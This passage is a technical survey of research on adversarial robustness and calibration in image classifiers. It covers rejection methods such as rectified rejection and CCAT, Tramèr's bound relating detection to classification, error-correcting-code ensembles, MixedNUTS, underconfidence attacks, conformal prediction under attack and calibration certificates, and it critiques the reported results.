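The probability of the true class, which Pang and colleagues call true confidence, would be a much better basis for refusal than ordinary confidence. If a network gives "dog" 0.8 and "cat" 0.15 for a cat image, its confidence is 0.8 but its true confidence is 0.15. When confidence is above one half, true confidence is above one half for every correct answer and below it for every wrong one, because the probabilities add up to one. But nobody knows the true class when the system is in use.

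Their method, rectified rejection, trains a small additional network to estimate true confidence. This network takes the classifier's features and outputs a number $A(x)$ between 0 and 1, and the system uses the product

$$R(x) = \text{confidence}(x) \cdot A(x)$$

in place of confidence. The ideal value of $A(x)$ is the ratio of true confidence to confidence. It is 1 for a correct answer and 0.15/0.8, or about 0.19, for the cat that the network calls a dog.

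Pang and colleagues proved that the estimate $A(x)$ can be quite inaccurate and still separate right answers from wrong ones, as long as it is within $\xi/2$ of its ideal value and confidence exceeds $1/(2-\xi)$. With $\xi = 0.5$, the error can be up to 0.25 and confidence must exceed 0.67. For a correct answer, $R$ is then at least 0.67 × 0.75, or 0.5. For the wrong answer "dog", $A$ is at most 0.44, so $R$ is at most 0.35.

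The guarantee depends on $A(x)$ being accurate for the perturbed image, and an attacker can look for perturbations where it is not. The proof does not rule these out. The system also cannot check whether $A(x)$ is accurate, because computing the ideal value requires the true label. Pang and colleagues state that only some inputs satisfy the guarantee's conditions; in one test, about half of the perturbed images did.

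In their experiments, refusing answers based on $R$ alone added about one percentage point to adversarial training and TRADES, and about two to three points to CCAT. They also designed five attacks targeting both the label and $R$, and report that their method still outperformed the alternatives.

Another test measured the smallest perturbation that both changed the label and gave the image an $R$ above the median for training images. This perturbation had to be 2.6 times as large as the smallest one that changed the label alone. The test is harder on the attacker than a real system would be, because a real system would accept many images with an $R$ below the median. An older method, which refuses images based on an energy score computed from the logits, had almost the same ratio.

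### Is refusing easier than answering?

Many researchers have assumed that detecting a perturbed image is easier than classifying it correctly. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that the advantage is a factor of two in the size of the perturbations tolerated, if computation is ignored. He counts a detector as robust on an image if it classifies the clean version correctly and, for every perturbation within $\epsilon$, either gives the right label or rejects the image.

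From such a detector one can build a classifier that never refuses and is robust within $\epsilon/2$. Take $\epsilon = 8/255$ and a cat image that an attacker has changed by up to 4/255:

1. Run the detector on the perturbed image. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it refuses, search all images within 4/255 of the perturbed one for an image that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.

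The search must succeed because the original photograph lies within 4/255, and the detector accepts it. Any other image the search finds is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from the original, so the detector cannot have given it a wrong label, and the answer is always "cat". Error-correcting codes rely on the same reasoning, since a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

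The construction also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust within 4/255 can be made to withstand attacks within 8/255 if it refuses any image that has another image within 4/255 with a different label. An attack would get past this check only if every image within 4/255 of the attacked image got the same wrong label. If the attacked image is within 8/255 of the original, the image halfway between them is within 4/255 of both. That halfway image would have to get the wrong label, which contradicts the classifier's robustness within 4/255 of the original.

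The reverse construction shows how much refusal could improve robustness. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, an adversarially trained network had 71.24% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 53.20% at 8/255. If those measurements are right, the ideal detector built from this network would be robust on 71.24% of images at 8/255. But it would also refuse clean images too close to the decision boundary, which would reduce clean accuracy from 85.65% to 71.24%.

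The weak point of the argument is its reliance on searches. Checking every image within 4/255 is not feasible for a deep network, so the proof does not rule out a practical detector that is much better than any practical classifier. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to use extra computation at test time to improve robustness. The limit seems to be training data, since adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, and his constructions need no additional data. A claim of very robust detection therefore deserves the same scepticism as a claim of very robust classification at half the perturbation size.

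He applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have 75% robust accuracy at an l2 budget of 2.9, while the best classifier had 30% at 1.45. A detector for handwritten digits was reported to be robust at a budget larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. Most of the 14 papers reported tests against only fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

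The factor of two fits the results well when robustness is proved rather than tested with attacks. The best certified classifier that Tramèr considered had 39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. CCAT also passes the check on CIFAR-10, because its 31.6% accuracy at 0.03 implies an inefficient classifier with about the same accuracy at 0.015, and adversarially trained classifiers had already reached about 79% there.

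Wu and colleagues tried a rough version of the search in 2018. For each image perturbed by up to 0.010, they looked within another 0.010 for the version on which the network was most confident, and used the label the network gave that version. Of 9,000 attacks on 1,000 images, 352 had changed the label, and the search restored the correct label in 94 of those cases. It also changed 27 of the 8,648 labels that had stayed correct to wrong ones. Where the search failed, either it had not found the most confident version, or the network was confident in a wrong label for some image within that distance.

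### Forcing a classifier to refuse

The error measures used by Stutz and colleagues and by Tramèr count refusing a perturbed image as a success, but a refusal can be a failure for someone who depends on the answers. An attacker who cannot get a wrong label accepted may still be able to stop the system from answering, or cause more refusals than the people who check them can handle.

CCAT is designed to make a classifier lose confidence quickly as an image is perturbed. With a perturbation budget of 0.03, changing each colour value by one step on the scale from 0 to 255 uses 13% of the budget, and the training label then gives the true class a probability of only 0.32. The acceptance threshold on SVHN is about 0.6, so the network learns to lower its confidence below the threshold after such a change, if the change is in a harmful direction.

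Fentham, Parker and Ryan (2023), in *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery*, observed the effect on handwritten digits. They computed perturbations of size 0.05 on a separate, ordinary network, which still classified 93.9% of the altered digits correctly. CCAT classified 91.2% of them correctly without a confidence threshold, but rejected all of them with a threshold of 0.3. An attacker can therefore make CCAT reject images without access to its weights, using perturbations that rarely fool an ordinary classifier.

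One could instead lower confidence only where an image has changed beyond recognition. *Adversarial Unlearning*, by Setlur, Eysenbach and colleagues (2022), does this for a different purpose, which is to improve accuracy on clean images. The method takes one gradient step about ten times as long as in adversarial training and rewards high entropy, meaning spread-out probabilities, at the resulting point:

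$$\min_\theta \; L(\theta, x, y) - \lambda\, H\big(f(x + \alpha \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))\big)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the network's output. Setlur and colleagues argue that such a step exaggerates accidental patterns in the training images, which teaches the network to ignore them. The method improved clean accuracy in 22 of 24 comparisons, typically by one to three percentage points.

The length of the step mattered in a small example with a linear classifier, where a short step left the classifier more dependent on noise than ordinary training did. A slightly altered input still contains the feature that identifies its class, and lowering confidence there trains the classifier to ignore that feature too. Lowering confidence close to an image therefore calls for caution, although CCAT's clean accuracy falls only slightly, perhaps because half of each batch is unaltered.

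Fentham and colleagues tried to reduce refusals by correcting small disturbances and refusing only large ones. Like the ensemble of Philippon and Gagné, their system for digits has 16 separate networks that each predict one bit of a 16-bit string. The codewords, which again differ from one another in at least eight bits, come from a Reed-Muller code, a standard error-correcting code. If the string is within three bits of a codeword, the system returns that codeword's class, and otherwise it refuses.

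With this rule, an attacker has to flip four bits to force a refusal and at least five to get a wrong answer. If the system accepts only exact matches, a wrong answer takes at least eight flips, but a single flip forces a refusal. Correcting more bits therefore makes refusals harder to force but wrong answers easier to get.

Fentham and colleagues compared this system with CCAT and with a vote among 16 ordinary networks, using l-infinity PGD attacks on each system. Each cell gives the percentages of digits that the system answered correctly, refused and answered wrongly.

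| System | Size 0.05 | Size 0.10 | Size 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT, threshold 0.3 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Vote, no refusals | 94.8 / 0 / 5.2 | 76.9 / 0 / 23.1 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Vote, unanimous only | 85.6 / 12.9 / 1.5 | 50.6 / 39.8 / 9.6 | 0 / 5.5 / 94.5 |
| Code, exact matches only | 79.0 / 20.4 / 0.6 | 41.4 / 56.4 / 2.2 | 0 / 58.9 / 41.1 |
| Code, three bits corrected | 95.7 / 1.5 / 2.8 | 89.1 / 3.6 / 7.3 | 2.1 / 9.0 / 88.9 |

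Listing the three outcomes separately shows how much refusal reduces the number of correct answers. At a perturbation size of 0.10, the code with correction answers 89.1% of the digits correctly and CCAT answers none. CCAT's zeros for wrong answers are too favourable, because these attacks did not look for confident mistakes. Stutz and colleagues used attacks that did, and found a robust error of 7.4% for CCAT on the same digits at a size of 0.30.

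The code's figures are also upper limits on its robustness. To obtain gradients, Fentham and colleagues replaced the final comparison with codewords by a small neural network, and they did not target each wrong class in turn, the attack that had defeated an earlier code-based ensemble. Correcting bits also makes the system answer when it should not. With three bits corrected, it assigned a digit to 33% of pure-noise images, all of which CCAT refused. At a perturbation size of 0.30, it gave a wrong answer for 88.9% of the digits, whereas ordinary adversarial training for that size had a robust error of 1.7% in the tests by Stutz and colleagues.

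## Are robust classifiers well calibrated, and do they stay so under attack?

A system that declines to answer when unsure needs a classifier that is less confident when it is wrong. On clean images, this property is linked to robustness. Qin and colleagues found that networks tend to be most overconfident about the images that are easiest to attack. The pattern was weaker on ImageNet, where predictions on the most easily attacked tenth of the images were relatively well calibrated. On all three datasets they tested, networks trained from different random initializations also disagreed more about the easily attacked images.

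### Softer labels for easily attacked images

Qin and colleagues used this association to improve calibration. Instead of softening every label equally, their method, adversarial robustness based adaptive label smoothing (AR-AdaLS), sets the amount of smoothing separately for images that are easy and hard to attack:

1. Attack the training images and a set of held-out images, and sort each set into ten equal groups by the length of the shortest perturbation found.
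2. Train for one pass through the data, starting with one-hot labels.
3. In each held-out group $r$, compare the network's average confidence with its accuracy.
4. Adjust the true class's label probability $q_r$ in the matching training group, divide the rest equally among the other classes and return to step 2.

The adjustment in step 4 is

$$q_r \leftarrow q_r - \eta\,(\mathrm{conf}_r - \mathrm{acc}_r)$$

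Suppose that on the most easily attacked held-out group, the network's average confidence is 0.90 but its accuracy is only 80%. With $\eta = 0.5$, the true class's label in the matching training group falls from 1 to 0.95, and each of the nine other classes gets about 0.006. If the network is underconfident on the group after a later pass, the label rises again. Sorting the training images by confidence instead would not work, because the network becomes almost certain about nearly all of them.

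The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) in percent. The corrupted images have faults such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels | 2.49 | 6.11 | 16.7 | 10.7 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.80 | 4.26 | – | – |
| Label smoothing | 1.07 | 2.76 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| Adaptive smoothing, one group | 1.23 | 2.65 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
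| Adaptive smoothing, ten groups | 0.64 | 2.27 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 0.90 | 2.21 | 6.5 | 4.2 |

Comparing one group with ten shows that ranking by robustness helps in every column, and most on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. On clean CIFAR-10 images, temperature scaling achieves nearly the same result without retraining. The attack takes a lot of computation if the ranking is kept up to date during training, and another way of identifying difficult images might work as well.

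AR-AdaLS left accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 79.2%. Qin and colleagues don't report robust accuracy, and there is little reason to expect it to improve, because the method trains the network only on clean images and uses the attack only to sort them.

### Are robust networks better calibrated?

In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) took 71 robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard and trained an ordinary counterpart for each network design. They then measured each network's average confidence in its right and wrong answers, both on clean images and under two attacks, PGD and Square Attack.

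Robust networks were consistently less confident in their wrong answers than ordinary networks, even on clean images. They were also less confident in their right answers, so they were not always better calibrated. For example, a robust network with 85% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.65 has an expected calibration error (ECE) of at least 20%. An ordinary network with 95% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.98 is overconfident by only 3 points on average.

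Grabinski and colleagues report a much lower average calibration error for robust networks on clean CIFAR-10 images, 0.19 compared with 0.67. But 0.67 is implausible as an ordinary expected calibration error, since Guo and colleagues measured 0.046 for a conventional network on the same dataset. The averages for right and wrong answers are safer evidence, but even these do not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because some of the robust networks were trained on extra images that their counterparts were not.

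Network design also influenced confidence. Networks with hypersphere embedding had unusually low confidence in both right and wrong answers, with or without adversarial training, as one would expect from a softmax over unscaled cosines. Two robust networks, one with modified downsampling and one with a learnable activation function, had high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. One example of each is not enough to show that these components were responsible.

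A system that refuses doubtful answers depends mostly on confidence being higher for right answers than for wrong ones. On clean images, confidence separated the two about equally well in robust and ordinary networks. Under PGD, ordinary networks were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right, while low confidence still identified many of the robust networks' mistakes. This advantage mostly disappeared under Square Attack, which none of the networks had been trained against. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks overfit to the kind of attack used in training.

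Another explanation is that the two attacks stop at different points. Square Attack stops as soon as the label changes, so its images probably lie just past the decision boundary, where even an ordinary network has low confidence. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label changes, which moves the image further into the wrong class. The Square Attack in this comparison also seems to have been mild, because ordinary networks were at least as accurate as robust ones under it. A Square Attack that continued until the network was confident in the wrong answer would be a better test of the overfitting explanation.

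### Combining a robust network with an accurate one

Robust networks tend to be more confident in their right answers under attack than in their wrong answers on clean images. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found this difference in a varied set of published networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and used it to recover some of the clean accuracy that robust training loses. The method averages the probabilities of a robust network and an accurate but fragile one, giving the robust network a weight $\alpha$ of at least one half. It first converts the accurate network's output to a probability of 1 for its chosen class, so that network cannot become more confident under attack than on clean images.

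Suppose $\alpha = 0.75$. On a clean cat image, the robust network wrongly gives "dog" 0.40 and "cat" 0.35, while the accurate network answers "cat". The average is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51 for "cat" and 0.30 for "dog", so the accurate network corrects the mistake. If an attack then makes the accurate network answer "truck" while the robust network gives "cat" 0.60 and "truck" 0.10, the average is 0.45 for "cat" and 0.33 for "truck", so the combined prediction is still correct.

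In general, the robust network's answer prevails whatever the accurate network returns, as long as its highest probability exceeds the next by more than

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

which is one third here. The combination works best if the robust network's mistakes on clean images fall below this threshold and its correct answers under attack stay above it. Bai and colleagues therefore adjust the robust network's logits to increase the difference. They rescale each image's logits to a standard range, suppress the low ones and raise the result to a power. With a power of 3, values of 2 and 1 become 8 and 1, so the gap grows sevenfold. Values of 1.1 and 1 become 1.33 and 1, so that gap only about triples. The adjustment has three parameters, which they choose by trying 512 combinations on the outputs for clean and attacked images. Neither network needs retraining.

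Compared with the robust network alone, MixedNUTS gained 7.86 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and lost 0.87 points of robust accuracy. An earlier method, which trains an additional network to control the mixing, gained 9.99 points of clean accuracy from the same pair of networks but lost 3.95 points of robust accuracy. MixedNUTS made 28.5% fewer errors on clean images and 4.7% more under attack on CIFAR-10, and 12.1% fewer on clean images and 2.6% more under attack on ImageNet.

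Converting the accurate network's prediction to a probability of 1 removes its gradient, which could have made standard attacks miss adversarial examples, so Bai and colleagues adapted AutoAttack to work around this. The threshold also gives some reassurance, because an attacker must still reduce the robust network's lead below it, even if the accurate network is easy to fool. The method needs only a difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. It doesn't rely on calibration, since the adjustment deliberately distorts the robust network's probabilities.

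### Margin and Consistency Supervision

Some newer training methods aim for calibration and robustness together. Khazem (2026), in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, added two terms to the cross-entropy. One penalises logit margins below 1, and the other penalises differences between the probabilities for an image $x$ and for a slightly noisy or blurred copy $\tilde x$:

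$$L = -\log p_y(x) + 0.1\,\max\big(0,\,1 - M(x)\big)^2 + 0.5\,D_{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde x)\big)$$

Here $M$ is the logit margin, and the KL divergence $D_{KL}$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. An image with a logit margin of 2 adds nothing to the margin term, while one with a margin of 0.4 adds 0.1 × 0.36. A network could reduce this term by scaling up its logits, but that would usually increase the differences that the consistency term penalises. Khazem reports that the average margin on CIFAR-100 grew by 58% and the length of the logit vector by about 5%.

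With a 50-layer network, the method raised accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images from 63.4% to 69.2% and reduced ECE from 24.6% to 3.1%. Label smoothing gave the same ECE but only 65.4% accuracy. After temperature scaling, the ordinary network's ECE was 3.4% and the new method's was 2.7%, so temperature scaling achieved most of the improvement in calibration without the new loss. In an experiment with another network, the consistency term improved calibration more than the margin term did.

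The robustness in Khazem's title is to common corruptions such as noise, blur and bad weather. Khazem ran no adversarial attacks and states that the method does not target adversarial robustness. The size of the gain on corrupted images is uncertain. For the same 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, the improvement is from 39.9% to 43.5% in one table and from 42.4% to 43.1% in another. Part of the gain comes from corruptions that resemble the noise and blur used in training. Accuracy rose by 0.8 points on weather effects and 1.3 points on digital faults, neither of which overlaps with the training corruptions.

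Khazem motivates the method with the guaranteed radius, which is the logit margin divided by the network's sensitivity, and reports that this ratio more than doubled, from 0.47 to 1.03. But he measured sensitivity by averaging over random noise, while a guarantee depends on the worst direction. For a linear score on an image with 3,072 values, a random perturbation typically has about 1/55 of the effect of the worst perturbation of the same length. The doubled ratio therefore describes stability under noise and is no evidence of robustness to attack. The margins used to compute it are also questionable, because the paper lists identical averages, 2.31 and 3.64, for two different network designs.

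### Attacks that change only the confidence

An attacker can reduce a classifier's confidence in the answer "cat" from 0.84 to 0.30 without changing the answer. This does not affect robust accuracy, but it could make a system refuse the image or send it to a person for checking. Martínez-Martínez, Holodnak and colleagues (2026) call these underconfidence attacks in *Improving Vision Model Robustness against Misclassification and Uncertainty Attacks*. They mention unnecessary interventions and delayed diagnoses among the possible harms, and found that adversarially trained networks remain vulnerable.

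They designed two such attacks. One gives two classes nearly equal probabilities, such as 0.48 for "cat" and 0.47 for "dog". The other, ConfSmooth, spreads the probability over all classes, for example 0.11 for "cat" and about 0.10 for each of the other nine. In tests with six network designs and seven datasets, including medical images, their approach did more damage than the best earlier attack in 14 of 15 combinations of data and design.

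Their defence, Underconfidence Adversarial Training, trains the network on perturbations of this kind. In the designers' own tests on CIFAR-10, it gave the highest robustness against all the underconfidence attacks they tried. In those tests it also did as well as adversarial training or better against attacks that change the label, with half as many gradient steps. This is plausible, because a perturbation that makes two classes nearly equal brings the image close to the decision boundary. Training the network to classify that image correctly should move the boundary outwards, much as Max-Margin Adversarial training does.

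The defence aims to keep a network confident under perturbation, whereas Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training (CCAT) trains it to become less confident as the perturbation grows. Staying confident makes it harder for an attacker to force the network to refuse to answer, but if an attack does change the answer, the network's confidence is less likely to reveal the error. Which approach is better depends on whether a wrong answer or a missing answer does more harm.

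### Sets of answers under attack

A classifier can return a set of classes that contains the true one at a stated rate, instead of a single class with a confidence. Split conformal prediction builds such sets from any trained network. For a target of 90%, it takes the probability that the network gives the true class of each held-out image and chooses a threshold that about 90% of these probabilities reach. The set for a new image contains every class whose probability reaches the threshold. If the threshold is 0.20, an image with probabilities of 0.84 for "cat" and 0.11 for "dog" gets the set {cat}, and one with 0.55 and 0.40 gets {cat, dog}.

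The coverage guarantee holds even if the network is poorly calibrated, as long as new images statistically resemble the held-out ones. An attack breaks this condition. If it changes the probabilities to 0.15 for "cat" and 0.70 for "dog", the set is {dog}, which omits the correct label, "cat".

Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, studied what happens when the held-out images are attacked too. The attack lowers the probability of the true class, so the threshold falls, perhaps to 0.10, and the set in the example becomes {cat, dog}. Qian and Xing showed that coverage rises with the strength of the attack on the held-out images. Coverage returns to the target if the later attack is equally strong. If the later attack is weaker, the sets are larger than necessary and contain the right answer more often than the target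 requires.

Since the strength of a future attack is unknown, Qian and Xing allow some deviation from the target, such as coverage between 87% and 93%. For small perturbations, they derived a continuous range of attack strengths over which coverage stays within these limits. A stronger attack on the held-out images moves this range upwards without widening it. The range is wider for networks whose probabilities change slowly as the image changes. Adversarial training also produced smaller prediction sets, which are more useful because a set of all ten classes always contains the correct class but doesn't help identify it.

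The experiments used only the one-step fast gradient sign method, both to perturb the held-out images and to test the sets. One-step tests overstate robust accuracy, so the measured coverage is probably too high as well.

### Certificates for calibration

A certificate that a perturbation cannot change a label does not protect the label's confidence, unless it is based on a bound on how much the logits can change. In the earlier example of such a bound, a perturbation of length 0.3 could reduce a logit gap from 4 to no less than 1.6, which with two classes would lower confidence from 0.98 to no less than 0.83. Assessing calibration also requires knowing how often the classifier's answers are right.

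Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, try to limit the miscalibration that an attacker can cause within each confidence bin. For bin $k$ and an l2 budget $R$, their limit is the sum of three terms:

$$\mathrm{Cal}_k + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2 m_k}} + L_k R$$

$\mathrm{Cal}_k$ is the gap between accuracy and average confidence on clean held-out images. The square root accounts for sampling error, given $m_k$ images in the bin and an error rate $\alpha$ of 5%. The last term accounts for the change in confidence under attack, where $L_k$ is the steepest slope of the confidence at any image in the bin. The limit applies only to images far enough from the edges of the bin that the perturbation should not move them out of it.

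Suppose a bin has 1,000 images, a gap of 0.03 and a steepest slope of 2. At a budget of 0.1, the limit is the gap of 0.03, plus a sampling term of 0.043, plus 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, which comes to about 0.27. With only 100 images, the sampling term rises to 0.136 and the limit to about 0.37.

This is not a strict proof, for two reasons. Fillioux and colleagues measure the slope only at the image itself, as the large margin loss does, but the confidence may change more steeply elsewhere within the budget. They also use the sampling term to cover the change in accuracy under attack, although sampling theory does not limit how many answers an attacker can change. This does no harm in bins above 0.5 if the slope estimate is right, because an answer can change only where two classes tie, and tied classes cannot have probabilities above one half. In lower bins, an answer can change while its confidence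 stays in the same bin.

The experiments used 11 sets of medical images and a perturbation budget of 0.1. With vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, the limit on miscalibration held in 90% to 99% of bins on the eight datasets where test images resembled the held-out ones. Two simpler methods, which used the miscalibration measured on perturbed held-out images as their limit, succeeded in fewer than half of the bins. On the other three datasets, the limit often failed. With an 18-layer ResNet, it held in only 23% to 57% of bins, depending on the attack.

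The limits were also loose. For the two smaller transformers, they differed from the measured miscalibration by an average of 0.32 to 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. A bin with a gap of 0.05 could therefore have a limit of 0.4 or more, which is too high to help a doctor much in deciding whether to trust a confidence of 0.9. Fillioux and colleagues describe the work as an exploratory first step.

### Does stability reveal more than confidence?

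A classifier's answer looks unreliable if it changes when the photograph is slightly rotated or blurred, so stability could help decide which answers to trust. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested this idea in 201 evaluations on natural and medical images. They applied six mild changes to each image: rotation, brightness, noise, contrast, blur and compression. Their consistency score combines how often the label stayed the same with how little the confidence changed.

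On clean images, the consistency score detected mistakes less well than ordinary confidence in every family of networks, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation for conventional image networks. Kalita and Singh explain the weaker detection with the inequality behind Lipschitz-margin certificates. It implies that a change to the image can alter the answer only if it moves the list of logits by at least the logit margin divided by $\sqrt{2}$. The answer's stability therefore depends on the margin, which the network's output already contains, and on how far the logits move. Stability can add information to the margin only if the logits move more for wrong answers than for right ones with the same margin.

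Kalita and Singh measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Among clean images with similar margins, the size of the movement had an AUROC of 0.515, so it was almost useless for predicting whether the answer was right.

The same inequality gives a stability check that takes little compute. The check measures the movement on held-out images without labels and uses the conformal method to choose a margin large enough for nearly all of them. A new image with a larger margin passes without running the network again. In 84 runs, the rate of images that passed but then changed label never exceeded the stated limit. This guarantee covers the six mild changes, not the worst perturbation within a budget.

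Stability did add information when an attack had made confidence misleading. Under PGD with a budget of 2/255, confidence scored 0.37 at telling attacked images from clean ones, meaning attacked images usually had the higher confidence. The consistency score reached 0.83, as Kalita and Singh had predicted before running the test. It also helped on images with added noise, but a detector fitted to noise did not generalize to other kinds of corruption.

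An attacker who knows about the check can search for a wrong answer that is stable under the six changes. Kalita and Singh found that such an attack evades the detector but changes the label much less often. The check therefore makes an attack harder but not impossible. Its advantage at 2/255 may not hold at 8/255.

### Does calibration cause robustness?

Neither calibration nor robustness guarantees the other, because rescaling a network's logits changes its confidence without moving its decision boundary. Temperature scaling improves calibration this way without making the classifier more robust. Multiplying a robust network's logits by 10 would make it grossly overconfident but no less robust.

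Training for robustness often reduces overconfidence, but it does not reliably produce good calibration. In Qin and colleagues' comparison on clean images, CCAT had an ECE of 2.4% on CIFAR-10, about the same as the ordinary network's 2.5%, but 8.0% on CIFAR-100, where the ordinary network had 6.1%. A method that calibrates confidence on perturbed images can therefore worsen calibration on clean ones.

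Shared causes explain the association better. An unusual cat that resembles a dog is likely to be close to the decision boundary and hard to classify, yet ordinary training makes the network too confident about it. Adversarial training moves the boundary away from many images. It also penalises confident mistakes on perturbed images, which discourages the network from lowering its loss by raising its confidence everywhere. This explanation fits the experiments, but none of them varied one cause while holding the other fixed.
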